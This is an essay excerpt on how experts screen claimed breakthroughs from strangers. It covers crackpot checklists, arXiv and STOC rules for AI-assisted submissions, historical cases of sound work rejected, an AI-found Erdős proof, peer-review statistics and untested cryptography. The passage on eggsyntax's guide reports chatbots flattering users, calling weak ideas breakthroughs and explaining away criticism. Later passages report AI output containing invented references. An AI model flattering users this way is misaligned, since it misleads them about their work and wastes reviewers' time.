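| Aaronson | No TeX, pages of standard material, talk of "deep philosophical implications" | A misunderstood question, an argument that proves too much, conflict with a known impossibility result, a proof that fades into "seems to work", no new idea, no use of earlier work, techniques too weak for the problem |

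About 21 of the 36 items on Baez's list concern only form. Carroll's demand for a clear presentation is about content, since he wants a theory definite enough for a stranger to test.

The form of a paper is evidence only because of what it suggests about the author. People who have never studied mathematics at a university often don't know TeX, and they often don't know the mathematics either. But typing a proof in Word doesn't make it less valid. Aaronson himself names two quantum computing pioneers, David Deutsch and Lov Grover, who have written breakthrough papers and don't use TeX. A commenter added the topologist Cliff Taubes.

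Aaronson says the TeX test catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, which is presumably a guess. Even if the figure is right, the test is weak. If 40% of unsound papers and 95% of sound ones pass, then at the 0.5% base rate from the earlier example, only about 1.2% of the papers that pass are sound. The test saves a lot of reading, but a reader has almost as much reason to doubt a paper after it passes as before.

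A sign in a paper's content can be much stronger, because it can reveal an error no matter who wrote the paper. Aaronson's example of proving too much comes from a puzzle called 3SAT, which involves choosing "true" or "false" for each of many variables to satisfy a long list of conditions, each on three variables. Many researchers believe that the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of variables, but proving it would settle whether P equals NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. In the easier puzzle 2SAT, each condition involves two variables, and a fast method for solving it is well known. Suppose a paper claims to prove that 3SAT takes exponential time, but its argument never depends on the conditions having three variables. The same argument would prove that 2SAT takes exponential time, which is false, so at least one step must be wrong, even if the reader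 can't find it.

A commenter who reviewed papers of this kind once raised the 2SAT problem with an author, who replied that the crucial lemma didn't hold for 2SAT because 2SAT has a fast algorithm. This doesn't answer the objection, because the author needed to point to a step in the proof that works for three variables and fails for two. The graph isomorphism paper had a similar problem, since somebody later argued that its approach, if sound, would also have shown that P equals NP.

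A conflict with an impossibility result can also be grounds for rejecting a paper. Aaronson had spent four months proving that even a quantum computer needs many steps to find two inputs for which a function gives the same output. Once or twice this let him reject a paper without reading it, because the paper claimed to need fewer steps than he had proved necessary. Like the patent examiner, he could do this because he had a proof that covered every possible method.

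Not all signs of content are this strong. Three of Aaronson's are matters of judgment: the lack of a new idea, the failure to build on earlier work and the weakness of the techniques. One commenter objected that readers applying them would have rejected "PRIMES is in P", the 2002 paper in which Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena gave the first fast method that always decides correctly whether a number is prime. The paper was correct, though most of its techniques came from a first graduate course in algebra. Aaronson disagreed that it showed these signs. He had seen a big new idea in it and a reason why nobody had thought of the idea earlier, and the problem had already seemed close to a solution. He may well have seen all this at first reading, but by 2008 everybody knew that the paper was correct, so the exchange can't show how reliably experts apply these signs to a paper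 before they know whether it is correct.

Aaronson says that his signs don't prove a paper wrong, especially if it shows only the later ones, nor does their absence prove it right. At some point somebody has to read the paper, and he suggests a graduate student. He also notes that the truth in mathematics eventually comes out, so mathematicians can learn whether their signs misled them. But they can learn this only for papers that somebody checks, which is one reason the outsiders who turned out to be right matter so much to the case against these checklists.

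In 2008, people were already discussing whether authors should write proofs in a form that a computer could check, so that nobody would have to guess from signs whether a proof was right. Aaronson compared this to wishing that everyone wore seat belts when the patient is already bleeding, and a commenter wondered whether it was possible for a serious modern problem. By 2026 it clearly was. A mathematician who receives a surprising proof from a stranger can now reasonably ask for a computer-checked version. Someone still has to confirm that the computer checked the same statement the author announced, but that takes much less work than reading the proof. Physics has no equivalent check for a new theory, because testing one requires experiments.

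The best signs take the most expertise to use. A volunteer can spot capital letters, but only someone who knows complexity theory will notice that an argument would also work for 2SAT. A busy reader is better off using form to decide what to read first and content to decide what to reject.

### arXiv's filters

Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post most of their new papers on arXiv, a website that makes them public before any journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check whether a submission is of scholarly interest and belongs in the category its author chose, but they don't referee it.

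Software does much of the sorting of papers on arXiv. *Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016), a sociological study of the site, describes how filtering algorithms helped arXiv grow from a mailing list for a few hundred researchers into one that handled thousands of papers a month with very little human work. Reyes-Galindo also found significant harm to authors whose papers had been filtered out of the main categories, and concluded that somebody needs to keep checking where arXiv draws its boundaries. Physics needs a stable core of accepted work, but a filter that protects the core too strictly will also keep out new ideas.

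Reyes-Galindo tested the filters too, with the sociologist Harry Collins and Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv. For *A Note Concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (2016), they ran four papers through the software to see whether it could tell normal papers from those that were controversial or that specialists no longer took seriously. It couldn't fully do so, but it was good at catching papers on fringe topics. Four papers are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is what one would expect, because a physicist defending an idea that the field has abandoned writes much like any other physicist. The paper differs in its standing among specialists, which isn't in the text.

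### Language models and the signs of form

Marlow could now ask a chatbot to tidy up his paper. Removing the capitals, the mention of nineteen years working alone and his own name would take 50 points off his score. Correcting the facts about the Moon and Einstein, defining etherium in equations, dropping the complaint about relativity and adding a specific prediction would take off another 72. If the chatbot overlooked the contradiction, the paper would score −2 on Baez's index even though its theory of gravity would still be impossible.

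Marlow might also come away more confident. eggsyntax's September 2025 LessWrong guide, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, describes when this typically happens. The chatbot has agreed that the idea is a breakthrough, either in a conversation of more than eight turns or with its memory of earlier conversations switched on, and the user has never published peer-reviewed research on the subject. The chatbot may also have praised the user's brilliance or treated the user's doubts as evidence that the idea is right.

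These are warning signs for the author, who knows how the idea came about. A reader of the finished paper usually can't see them. That makes the guide more useful than a checklist for strangers, if the author is willing to look for them.

The guide then sets out three steps. First, the author asks a leading model with no memory of the project for a critical review, without revealing who wrote the work, since models tend to flatter authors. The author should decide beforehand how much weight to give the review, and should not take a bad one back to the original chatbot, which will probably explain the criticism away. Second, the author states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publicly registers its predictions, and runs an experiment that could prove it wrong. Eggsyntax says this step doesn't quite apply to pure mathematics. Third, the author writes the shortest and clearest version possible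 and asks other people for feedback.

A commenter objected that the second step describes science too narrowly, because scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, build instruments and find simpler ways to derive known predictions. The commenter would instead ask whether authors know the state of the art and have worked to make their idea useful to other scientists, which is close to what Carroll asked for in 2007. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but worried that people who had fooled themselves would seize on any exception. For most of the guide's intended readers, this worry seems justified. Some of the rejected posts add quantities with different units, an error that an author would have a good chance of noticing when trying to calculate a prediction.

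The guide also directs doubtful readers to LessWrong's rejected posts and to two of the forum's stated reasons for rejection. One is that the writing "seems likely in a 'LLM sycophancy trap'", meaning that a chatbot's flattery has probably misled the author. The other is a ban on work that a language model generated or heavily assisted. Neither reason depends on the post's claim being false, and the ban makes sense only as a way to save the moderators' time.

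### How arXiv changed its rules

arXiv has had to deal with the same problem on a much larger scale. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, an announcement on arXiv's blog. The last of these months also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

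Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has considered review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review, a rule it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025). 404 Media reported that arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of old rules and blamed language models for making such papers quick to write, especially those without new results. Because the rule leaves the decision to journals and conferences, a sound position paper by an author whom no journal will publish now has little chance of appearing on arXiv.

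In January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting an academic email address as sufficient for first-time authors, who now also need an endorsement from an established author in the field. An endorsement is strictly a sign of form, because it depends on who the author knows. But it is harder to fake than good prose, since an endorser who vouches for nonsense risks some embarrassment. The requirement also burdens the people least likely to know an endorser, including the outsiders Carroll was pretending to advise.

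Then, in May, arXiv announced that it would suspend authors for a year if their papers contained unchecked output from a language model. CERN Courier (2026) lists what counts as evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist and a leftover note from the model to fill in the real experimental numbers. A detection algorithm finds some of these papers, and readers report others. After the suspension, arXiv may require authors to show that their next papers, usually three, have passed peer review.

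An invented reference proves that no author checked it, though the paper's main result may still be right. Readers who can't verify everything have to rely on the authors' care, so an invented reference is a much better reason not to post a paper than ugly typesetting. But specialists in research integrity who welcomed the ban told Times Higher Education, in *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), that policing it at scale might be impossible. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that tools for catching such papers have a "short useful lifetime", because the models improve and authors adapt to whatever arXiv does. Careless authors will also be easier to catch than careful ones, who can still be completely wrong.

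The most drastic change came on October 1, 2026, when arXiv limited authors to two submissions per calendar month and three papers under consideration at once. Boboris explains that before AI, there was a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators had to restrain only the few people who far exceeded it. She calls the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, so good papers could wait days or weeks.

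The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) attacked the limit the next day. Rejected papers count towards it, and she argued that it makes how fast science enters the record depend on how many hours volunteers have, regardless of how much science people are doing. She has a point about productive researchers, but arXiv acted because submissions to its artificial intelligence category had, by her own figures, grown more than sixfold in two years.

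A limit of this kind can be applied without judging the papers. Prolific authors have to choose which of their papers to send, and they know better than any moderator which are weak. The limit does nothing about a crank with one theory, who needs only one submission.

### The STOC 2027 rules

People use language models to produce unsound work that looks sound, but theoretical computer scientists now also face sound work from people who can't explain it. In 2025, a commenter on the LessWrong guide doubted that anyone could use a model to do meaningful new research without being skilled enough to do it alone. A year later, *Explaining the New Policies*, from the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in the field, said that AI had made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems even if they don't understand the problem or the area.

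This undermines one of the better signs on the checklists, ignorance of the field. In 2007, Carroll could treat it as strong evidence against a claimed breakthrough because someone who didn't understand the subject had almost no way of getting the right answer. An author can now fail Carroll's first requirement and still submit a correct proof.

The committee also had practical worries. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, perhaps many more without new rules. It also feared losing a filter that had required no effort from its members. Researchers in the field used to hold back weak papers because they knew how high the standard was, and newcomers who don't know the standard won't.

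STOC's rules for 2027, which the committee calls experiments, limit each author to five submissions. Reviewers can see authors' names, and all submitted papers are public. Authors and reviewers may both use language models if they disclose it. The *Call for Papers* adds that reviewers will give substantial weight to clear writing and may reject a paper without a full review if it buries its main ideas. Even with the limit, submissions exceeded the committee's expectations. The public list has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as the year before, though there might have been more without the limit.

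Putting names on papers reverses the choice Aaronson made when he left authors' identities off his list. The committee's main reason is that authors should stand behind their work. But reviewers will also see who is famous, and they will be more tempted to rely on reputation when a paper's quality is harder to judge from its text.

The most original rule requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and how the authors overcame the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* say that an author must appear in the recording and give the talk, although AI may help to prepare the slides. An author who understands the proof can record this in an afternoon, but one who doesn't must either learn the material or read out a script. A well-rehearsed script might get through, because reviewers can't interrupt a recording with questions.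 Using a chatbot to learn the proof properly isn't cheating, since the committee wants speakers who understand their results.

Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because of a poor talk, even if its proof is correct and important. This is defensible for a conference, since part of its purpose is to let researchers learn from one another, and the paper remains public for anyone who wants to check it. It would be a bad way to decide whether the proof is correct.

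## Sound work that physics and mathematics turned away

Critics of crackpot checklists tend to cite people whose discoveries the experts of their day rejected and later had to accept. These cases show that experts sometimes reject sound work. Whether those mistakes outweigh the time that filtering saves depends on how much bad work experts receive and how much good work they reject along with it.

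### The Wolfskehl Prize

A prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem gave mathematicians an unusually good record of bad work. Pierre de Fermat stated in the 1630s that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. On June 27, 1908, the Göttingen Academy of Sciences announced a prize of 100,000 marks for a proof, with money from Paul Wolfskehl's will. Within a year, more than 620 people had claimed to have one, according to Times Higher Education. MacTutor's *27th June*, a note on a history of mathematics website, puts the eventual number of attempts in the thousands.

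Edmund Landau, who ran the mathematics department at Göttingen from 1909 to 1934, had to examine claimed proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. Simon Singh's *Fermat's Last Theorem* (1997) describes how dozens of confused proofs reached him every month and interrupted his research. Landau had hundreds of cards printed with thanks for the manuscript, a statement that the first mistake made the proof invalid, and blanks for its page and line. He gave each new manuscript to a student with a card to fill in.

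Landau's card was a much better answer than most form letters, because a student had to read far enough to find a real mistake, and the author could look it up and argue. Checking was also quick, since a single mistake is enough to invalidate a proof. If finding one took an hour, students, rather than Landau, would have spent about 620 hours on the first year's entries, or a third of one person's working year.

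Andrew Wiles, a professor at Princeton, published a proof in 1995 and collected the prize two years later. His first version would also have received a card, because it had a serious gap that took him about a year to repair. Singh reported in The Daily Telegraph's *The Wolfskehl Prize* that even after the award, amateurs looking for Fermat's own proof were still sending the Academy one or two letters a week.

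As far as anyone knows, none of the amateurs' proofs was right, so the Academy would have lost nothing by throwing them all away unread. But this is close to a worst case, because the prize attracted people who wanted the 100,000 marks and interested few serious mathematicians. Correct work is probably more common among papers written without the offer of a prize.

### Mayer and Helmholtz

The law of conservation of energy, which examiners now use against perpetual-motion machines, had trouble getting into print. One of its discoverers, the German physician Robert Mayer, had tried to build such a machine when he was ten, using a model water wheel that was supposed to pump its own water back up, according to Fowler's *The Discovery of Energy Conservation*.

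In 1840, as a ship's doctor in Java, Mayer noticed that the blood in European sailors' veins was surprisingly red. He reasoned that in a hot climate the body burns less food to keep warm and so takes less oxygen out of the blood. From this he leapt to the idea that heat and motion are forms of a single thing that can't be created or destroyed. In 1841 he sent a paper on this to the *Annalen der Physik und Chemie*, whose editor, Johann Poggendorff, ignored it.

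Mayer's first paper doesn't really belong in lists of great discoveries that editors missed, though it often appears in them. Moore, von Smolinski and colleagues, who translated it, call it a rejected manuscript in *On the first law of thermodynamics* (2014). R. Steven Turner, in his biographical article *Mayer, Julius Robert*, shows that Mayer didn't know basic mechanics. He measured the amount of motion in a body by its mass times its speed, which implied that a body moving twice as fast would give off twice as much heat when it stopped. It actually gives off four times as much. Mayer was angry about the silence but soon saw that the paper was inadequate, studied physics and mathematics, found the right measure and published a better paper in another journal in May 1842. The delay was less than a year and led to a sounder paper, although one of Landau's cards would have served Mayer better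 than silence.

The longer delay came after publication. The 1842 paper predicted that the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree would, as work, lift a kilogram 365 metres (the modern figure is about 427). Anybody could test this. Mayer had worked it out from published data. A gas takes more heat to warm by one degree if it is free to expand, because the extra heat does the work of pushing back whatever weighs on it. So he divided the work by the extra heat. But readers in 1842 saw only the number, because he left the derivation for later papers.

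Mayer received almost no recognition until after 1858, when Helmholtz and others took up his cause. By then he had attempted suicide and spent time in asylums. In 1871 the Royal Society gave him its Copley Medal. Turner thinks Mayer had little influence on science, because other people had independently established each of his main ideas before anyone noticed his work. The neglect therefore did fairly little harm to physics, though it was terrible for Mayer.

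Hermann Helmholtz was 26 when he gave the law a full mathematical treatment in 1847. The young members of the Berlin Physical Society loved it, according to *Pros and Cons* (2011), an account of the paper's reception, but Poggendorff turned it down. Historians usually say that he found it too theoretical for a journal of experimental physics. The rejection was a mistake, since the work was sound and important, but it did hardly any harm because the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond vouched for the paper and the publisher G. A. Reimer brought it out before the end of the year.

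### Waterston's theory of gases

John James Waterston, a Scottish engineer teaching naval cadets in Bombay, had no supporter like du Bois-Reymond. In 1845 he sent the Royal Society in London a paper on what physicists now call the kinetic theory of gases. He proposed that a gas consists of tiny particles that move about and bounce off one another. Their impacts on the walls of the container produce the pressure, and the temperature is proportional to the average of their mass times their speed squared.

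One of the Society's two referees called the paper "nothing but nonsense". The other thought the basic principle very hard to accept. Waterston had made a mistake in calculating the heat capacity of gases, but the referees rejected the paper because they found its starting point implausible. The Society printed a short abstract and, under its rules, kept the manuscript, which was Waterston's only copy.

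The physicist Lord Rayleigh found Waterston's paper in the Royal Society's archives in 1891 and published it the next year, about 46 years after Waterston had submitted it. Waterston had disappeared in 1883. August Krönig, Rudolf Clausius and James Clerk Maxwell had meanwhile developed the same kinetic theory of gases between 1856 and 1860, so the rejection delayed physics by roughly a decade rather than the full 46 years. Of the older cases, this is the clearest wrong rejection and the one that did the most harm, largely because Waterston couldn't send his paper anywhere else.

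Rayleigh still had some sympathy for the referees. In his introduction he advised unknown authors with highly speculative ideas to make a name first with work that is limited in scope and easy to judge. This is sensible advice for an author who wants readers, but in giving it Rayleigh also admitted that the Society had judged Waterston partly by his reputation.

### Ramanujan and Heegner

Srinivasa Ramanujan was a clerk in Madras with no degree when he began writing to English mathematicians about his discoveries. By the usual account, two Cambridge professors, Henry Baker and Ernest Hobson, gave him no help. M. J. M. Hill in London looked at some of the work and warned him about the pitfalls of infinite series. Ramanujan had claimed that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12. This is absurd as ordinary addition, but it has a precise meaning in a theory that Hill evidently didn't realize Ramanujan might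 have. Ramanujan later told another correspondent that anyone who heard the claim would think he belonged in an asylum.

That correspondent was G. H. Hardy, also at Cambridge. In January 1913 he received a letter full of formulas with almost no proofs, and he went through it with his colleague J. E. Littlewood. Some results were already known and some, about prime numbers, were wrong. A few were unlike anything Hardy had seen, and he decided they had to be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. He wrote back within weeks, and Ramanujan reached Cambridge in April 1914.

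Baker and Hobson had some excuse for turning Ramanujan away. An unknown clerk announcing marvellous results without proofs would score high on Baez's crackpot index, and a few of the results were false. But they could have made a quick test. Many of Ramanujan's formulas equate two expressions that a patient person can calculate by hand, and when the two sides of a strange formula agree to eight decimal places, it is very unlikely to be a crank's. The rejections delayed him by only months because he kept writing letters, but a less persistent man might have remained a clerk.

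Journal editors accepted Kurt Heegner's proof, but specialists did not. Ordinary whole numbers break into primes in only one way, but this can stop being true in a larger number system. With √−5 added, for instance, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Carl Friedrich Gauss had in effect conjectured that exactly nine systems of this type, each built from the square root of a negative number, keep unique factorisation. Heegner, a private scholar in Berlin who had worked on radio engineering, published a proof of this in 1952.

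Specialists thought Heegner's proof had a gap, because it relied on statements in an old textbook by Heinrich Weber that they believed nobody had proved, and they did not pursue it further. Heegner died in 1965. Alan Baker and Harold Stark each found a proof over the next two years, and when Stark went back to Heegner's paper, he found that its argument was essentially right. In 1969 he published a paper filling the gap, which was small.

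The specialists were right that something needed fixing, so their mistake differed from calling Waterston's theory nonsense. They assumed that a gap in the proof meant the proof failed. If someone had been required to write down exactly which step failed and why, as Landau's students were, he might have noticed fifteen years earlier that the step could be repaired.

### Liam Price and Erdős problem 1196

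In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with less mathematical training than Heegner, produced a correct proof that specialists had missed, and they took it seriously within days. Price had no advanced training in mathematics. He subscribed to ChatGPT and regularly gave it problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

Problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each such set A a score:

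f(A) = the sum of 1/(a log a) over every a in A

In 1966 he and two colleagues conjectured that if all the numbers in the set are at least x, the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had lowered the bound to about 1.399 and then got stuck. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of Price's query, proves the conjecture and shows that the excess is at most a constant divided by log x.

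The main idea of the proof is to start from a suitably chosen large number and repeatedly divide by randomly picked factors, so that from 12 the path might run to 4, then 2, then 1. Each number on the path divides all the earlier ones, so the path can include at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of its including each member therefore add up to at most 1. If the path includes each number n with probability very close to 1/(n log n), those probabilities also add up to roughly the set's score, so the score can't be much above 1.

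The hard part is finding a rule for the random choices that makes this happen. The rule from GPT-5.4 Pro's work divides n by q, a power of a prime p, with probability log p / log n. From 12, the path has about a 28% chance of going to 6, 28% of going to 3, and 44% of going to 4. Number theorists had long known the formula behind this rule. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* that the people who had worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

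Price knew none of this history when he entered the problem on April 13. The model took about 80 minutes to find the proof and another 30 to write it up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Price thought the result looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, a frequent collaborator and second-year mathematics student at Cambridge. Barreto saw that it was special and alerted the experts. The experts could find it on a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists Erdős's problems and professionals and amateurs discuss them.

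Price and Barreto already had a record there, including a mistake. On Christmas morning 2025 they announced a solution to problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. A crank would have defended the claim, but the pair accepted the correction and ten days later posted a solution to problem 728 that held up.

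By his own account, Price doesn't know enough mathematics to check the proofs he gets. The older checklists would have counted that heavily against him. Lichtman says that the raw proof was also badly written and that it took an expert to work out what it meant. But experts could work it out, and Barreto used software from the company Math, Inc. to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). Bloom had posted an exact statement of the problem long before, so nobody could argue about what the proof was supposed to establish.

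An author's credentials are evidence of whether a proof is right, but they stop mattering once somebody has checked it. Three weeks after his query, Price was a co-author of a paper with Tao, Lichtman and five others. Tao's blog post about the paper, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* on What's new (2026), distinguishes between producing a proof, verifying it and digesting it. He wrote that AI had made the first two very fast in this case, but that putting the argument in context still needed human experts and took longer.

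Credentials and contacts still affect who gets read. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without the background to verify an AI's output now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or ever will. Price's proof was short, and software could translate its area of mathematics into Lean, which was still unusual in the spring of 2026. He also knew Barreto. An equally good idea deep in a long machine-written manuscript might go unread.

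### What happens to the papers that journals reject

These cases are not a random sample. A sounder method is to take every paper submitted to a journal in some period and find out what became of the rejected ones. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) did this with 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, including 722 desk rejections, which editors made without sending the paper to referees. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* gives these figures and adds that 757 of the rejected papers later appeared in other journals.

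The researchers compared how often the published papers were cited. On average, accepted papers received more citations than rejected ones. Among the rejected papers, those sent to referees received more citations than those an editor had rejected without review, and papers with worse referee scores received fewer. But the journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without review.

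This last result is famous and sounds worse than it is. The journals rejected almost everything, so about 92% of the published papers in the study were ones they had turned down. If the editors had chosen their 62 papers at random, they would still have had about a one in three chance of rejecting all 14 of the top papers. The result is best read as showing no sign that the editors could pick out the very best papers, though 14 papers are too few to prove that they couldn't.

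The favorable averages are also weaker evidence than they look, because a paper in *The Lancet* gets more readers, and so more citations, than it would elsewhere. The comparison between desk-rejected papers and those rejected later is more convincing, because all of them appeared in other journals.

Other studies agree that rejected papers do worse on average. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* finds that rejected papers received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* examines the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, whose rejected papers averaged about 14 citations if another journal published them, compared with 34 for the papers it kept. Citation counts varied widely, however, and some rejected papers did very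 well.

These findings carry over only partly to proposals from strangers. Nearly everyone who submits a paper to *The Lancet* has relevant training, and other journals published 80% of the rejected papers, so the base rate of publishable work was far higher than Landau faced. Citations also measure attention rather than correctness. The difference between sorting ordinary work and recognising exceptional work probably does carry over. Siler and colleagues suspect that methods which raise the average quality of what a journal prints may also make it more likely to reject unconventional or outstanding papers.

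The medical authors could also submit their papers elsewhere. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* reports that 243 of 331 rejected papers were later published in 84 other journals, on average about nine months after the papers that the first journal had accepted. Rejection delayed Mayer and Helmholtz by roughly as long. Waterston had no second journal to try, and his paper stayed in an archive for decades.

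### Counting only the rescued

Lists of wrongly rejected work, which usually include several of these men and often the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, contain only work that later won recognition. Ten known cases would mean twenty wrong rejections if half of all wrongly rejected work is eventually recognised, and a thousand if one in a hundred is. Nobody knows the true share. Even Siler and colleagues, who began with a complete set of submissions, could not judge the quality of the 189 rejected papers that never appeared anywhere.

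Rejected work also tends to be rescued when someone else makes the same discovery. Physicists recognised Mayer's and Waterston's work after others had established the same ideas, and Stark vindicated Heegner after finding his own proof. In such cases the rejection delayed science by a few years at most, or only denied someone fair credit. If nobody else ever has the idea, the loss is much greater and goes unnoticed. Ramanujan is the worrying example, because some of what he sent to Hardy was so far from anyone else's work that it might have stayed unknown for a very long time.

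The lists also have the opposite bias, since they leave out the correct rejections. They show how often great discoveries were rejected at first. A reader with a stranger's manuscript needs to know how often rejected manuscripts turn out to be great discoveries, which can be a very different number. Even if experts had at first rejected every major discovery, a random entry for the Wolfskehl Prize would still have been worthless.

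The same problem came up in the discussion of Price's proof on Bloom's website, under *Erdős Problem #1196*. One contributor pointed out that people were running AI models on Erdős's problems thousands of times and reporting only the successes, so the proof might have been luck. The contributor suggested running the model again on the same problem and promising in advance to report any failures. Arb Research shared ten further runs in which it had asked the model not to search the internet. Eight ended with a claimed proof, mostly by the same general approach, so luck was a poor explanation. The success rate was far lower on a wider range of problems. In May, a Google DeepMind team reported that its best system had solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried.

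## Cryptography's distrust of untested designs

Once Liam Price's proof was in Lean, nobody had to trust his judgment or the model's. Cryptographers can't check a new cipher this way. Security proofs exist, but nearly all of them assume that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve, which nobody has proved. So cryptographers trust a cipher mainly because capable people have spent years looking for a break and found none. A break is a specific, demonstrated way in which the cipher fails to do what its designer says. This is the reasoning behind the maxim "don't roll your own crypto".

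### The inference that the maxim forbids

In his 2011 blog post *Schneier's Law*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier traces the idea to the computing pioneer Charles Babbage, who remarked in 1864 that everyone who knows even a little about deciphering is convinced that he can construct a cipher nobody else can solve. Ten years earlier, a Bristol dentist named John Thwaites had presented a centuries-old cipher as new, and Babbage had solved the message that Thwaites set him as a challenge. David Kahn made a similar remark about intelligent men and unbreakable ciphers in *The Codebreakers*, his 1967 history of cryptography.

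Schneier's own version, from 1998, is that anyone, clueless or expert, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". He added that the hard part is creating one that nobody else can break, even after years of analysis, and that the only way to show an algorithm is that strong is to have the best cryptographers try to break it. The writer Cory Doctorow named the idea Schneier's law in 2004.

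Babbage and Kahn were describing overconfidence. Schneier objects to a particular inference, "I can't break it, so it is secure." How much a failed attack proves depends on the attacker. Let d be the share of unsound designs that a given attacker would break in the time available. A sound design always survives, and an unsound one survives with probability 1 − d, so surviving the attack multiplies the odds that a design is sound by

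1 / (1 − d)

This factor is the ratio of s to f from the earlier arithmetic, with s equal to 1. If a beginner could break one unsound design in twenty, the factor is about 1.05, so the beginner's failure to break a design is almost no evidence that it is sound, whereas if a skilled team could break nine in ten, the factor is 10.

Phil Zimmermann, who later wrote the email encryption program PGP, was once such a beginner. In a passage from PGP's manual that a reader quoted to Schneier, he recalls inventing a "brilliant" cipher in college in the early 1970s. It added a stream of random-looking numbers to the message, and he thought even government intelligence agencies couldn't crack it. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in elementary codebreaking.

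He made the same mistake again in the first version of PGP, released in 1991, which used another cipher of his own. That summer, the cryptographer Eli Biham showed him serious weaknesses in the cipher, and the next version of PGP used a published one instead.

In 2006 Schneier wrote that when someone says they believe their system is secure, the first thing to ask is who they are and what they have broken. Brian Snow, a senior cryptographer at the US National Security Agency (NSA), similarly told Zimmermann that he would never trust an algorithm from someone who hadn't first spent a long time cracking codes. Zimmermann said that hardly anyone in commercial cryptography met this standard, and Snow replied that this made the NSA's job much easier.

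If the only evidence for a design is that its author couldn't break it, the strength of that evidence depends on the author's skill at breaking things. Considering that skill is therefore part of weighing the evidence, though it may look like judging a design by its author's credentials.

### Why a good review may not be enough

A skilled attacker's failure to break a cipher can be weak evidence that the cipher is secure. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999) describes a client who wanted to design his own encryption algorithm despite having no training in cryptography. Schneier's company, Counterpane, broke the first version in a day, the client's revised version in two days, and then a third version. The client was satisfied when the fourth version survived the 40 hours of work that the contract paid for.

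If one amateur design in a hundred is sound and Counterpane would break nine unsound designs in ten, a design it fails to break has only about a 9% chance of being sound. The client's fourth version probably deserved even less confidence, because he had changit three times in response to the same team's attacks, which would tend to remove the flaws this team could find and leave the others.

Schneier thought the client was in a way worse off than when he started. Any competent cryptographer who looked at the first version would have seen it was bad. The fourth came with a written report that professionals had failed to break it, and perhaps nobody would ever examine it as closely again unless someone used it in an important product. Schneier compares the client to an engineer whose first three bridges collapsed, the third after two weeks, and whose fourth has stood for a month.

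The comparison with bridges understates the risk of an untested cipher, because people notice when a bridge falls down. A broken cipher still encrypts and decrypts messages correctly, and whoever is secretly reading them has good reason to keep quiet. In the comments on *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier, 2015), one reader joked that he would happily fly in a plane tested by non-experts if it had made enough flights without crashing. Another replied that this works for reliability but not for security, since nobody can easily tell when the cryptography has "crashed".

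A bug in early software for ML-DSA, now a US standard for digital signatures, shows that a serious flaw can cause no visible errors. The software was supposed to hide the signer's secret key behind fresh random numbers in each signature, but the bug made these numbers repeat in pairs. Ivezic (2026), in *Bernstein Demonstrates ML-DSA Key Recovery in Under One Second*, explains that the signatures were still valid, so they passed the ordinary tests. Both official programs had the bug in 2017, and code with the same bug had generated the answers used to test them. An attacker who knows about the bug needs only the public key, two signatures and less than a second on a laptop to work out the equivalent of the secret key.

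Attackers also choose where to attack. A safety engineer can estimate how often a storm will hit a bridge, but an attacker looks for an input the designer never considered and can use it every time. If breaking any one of a system's ten parts is enough to break the whole system, the attacker will go for the weakest part.

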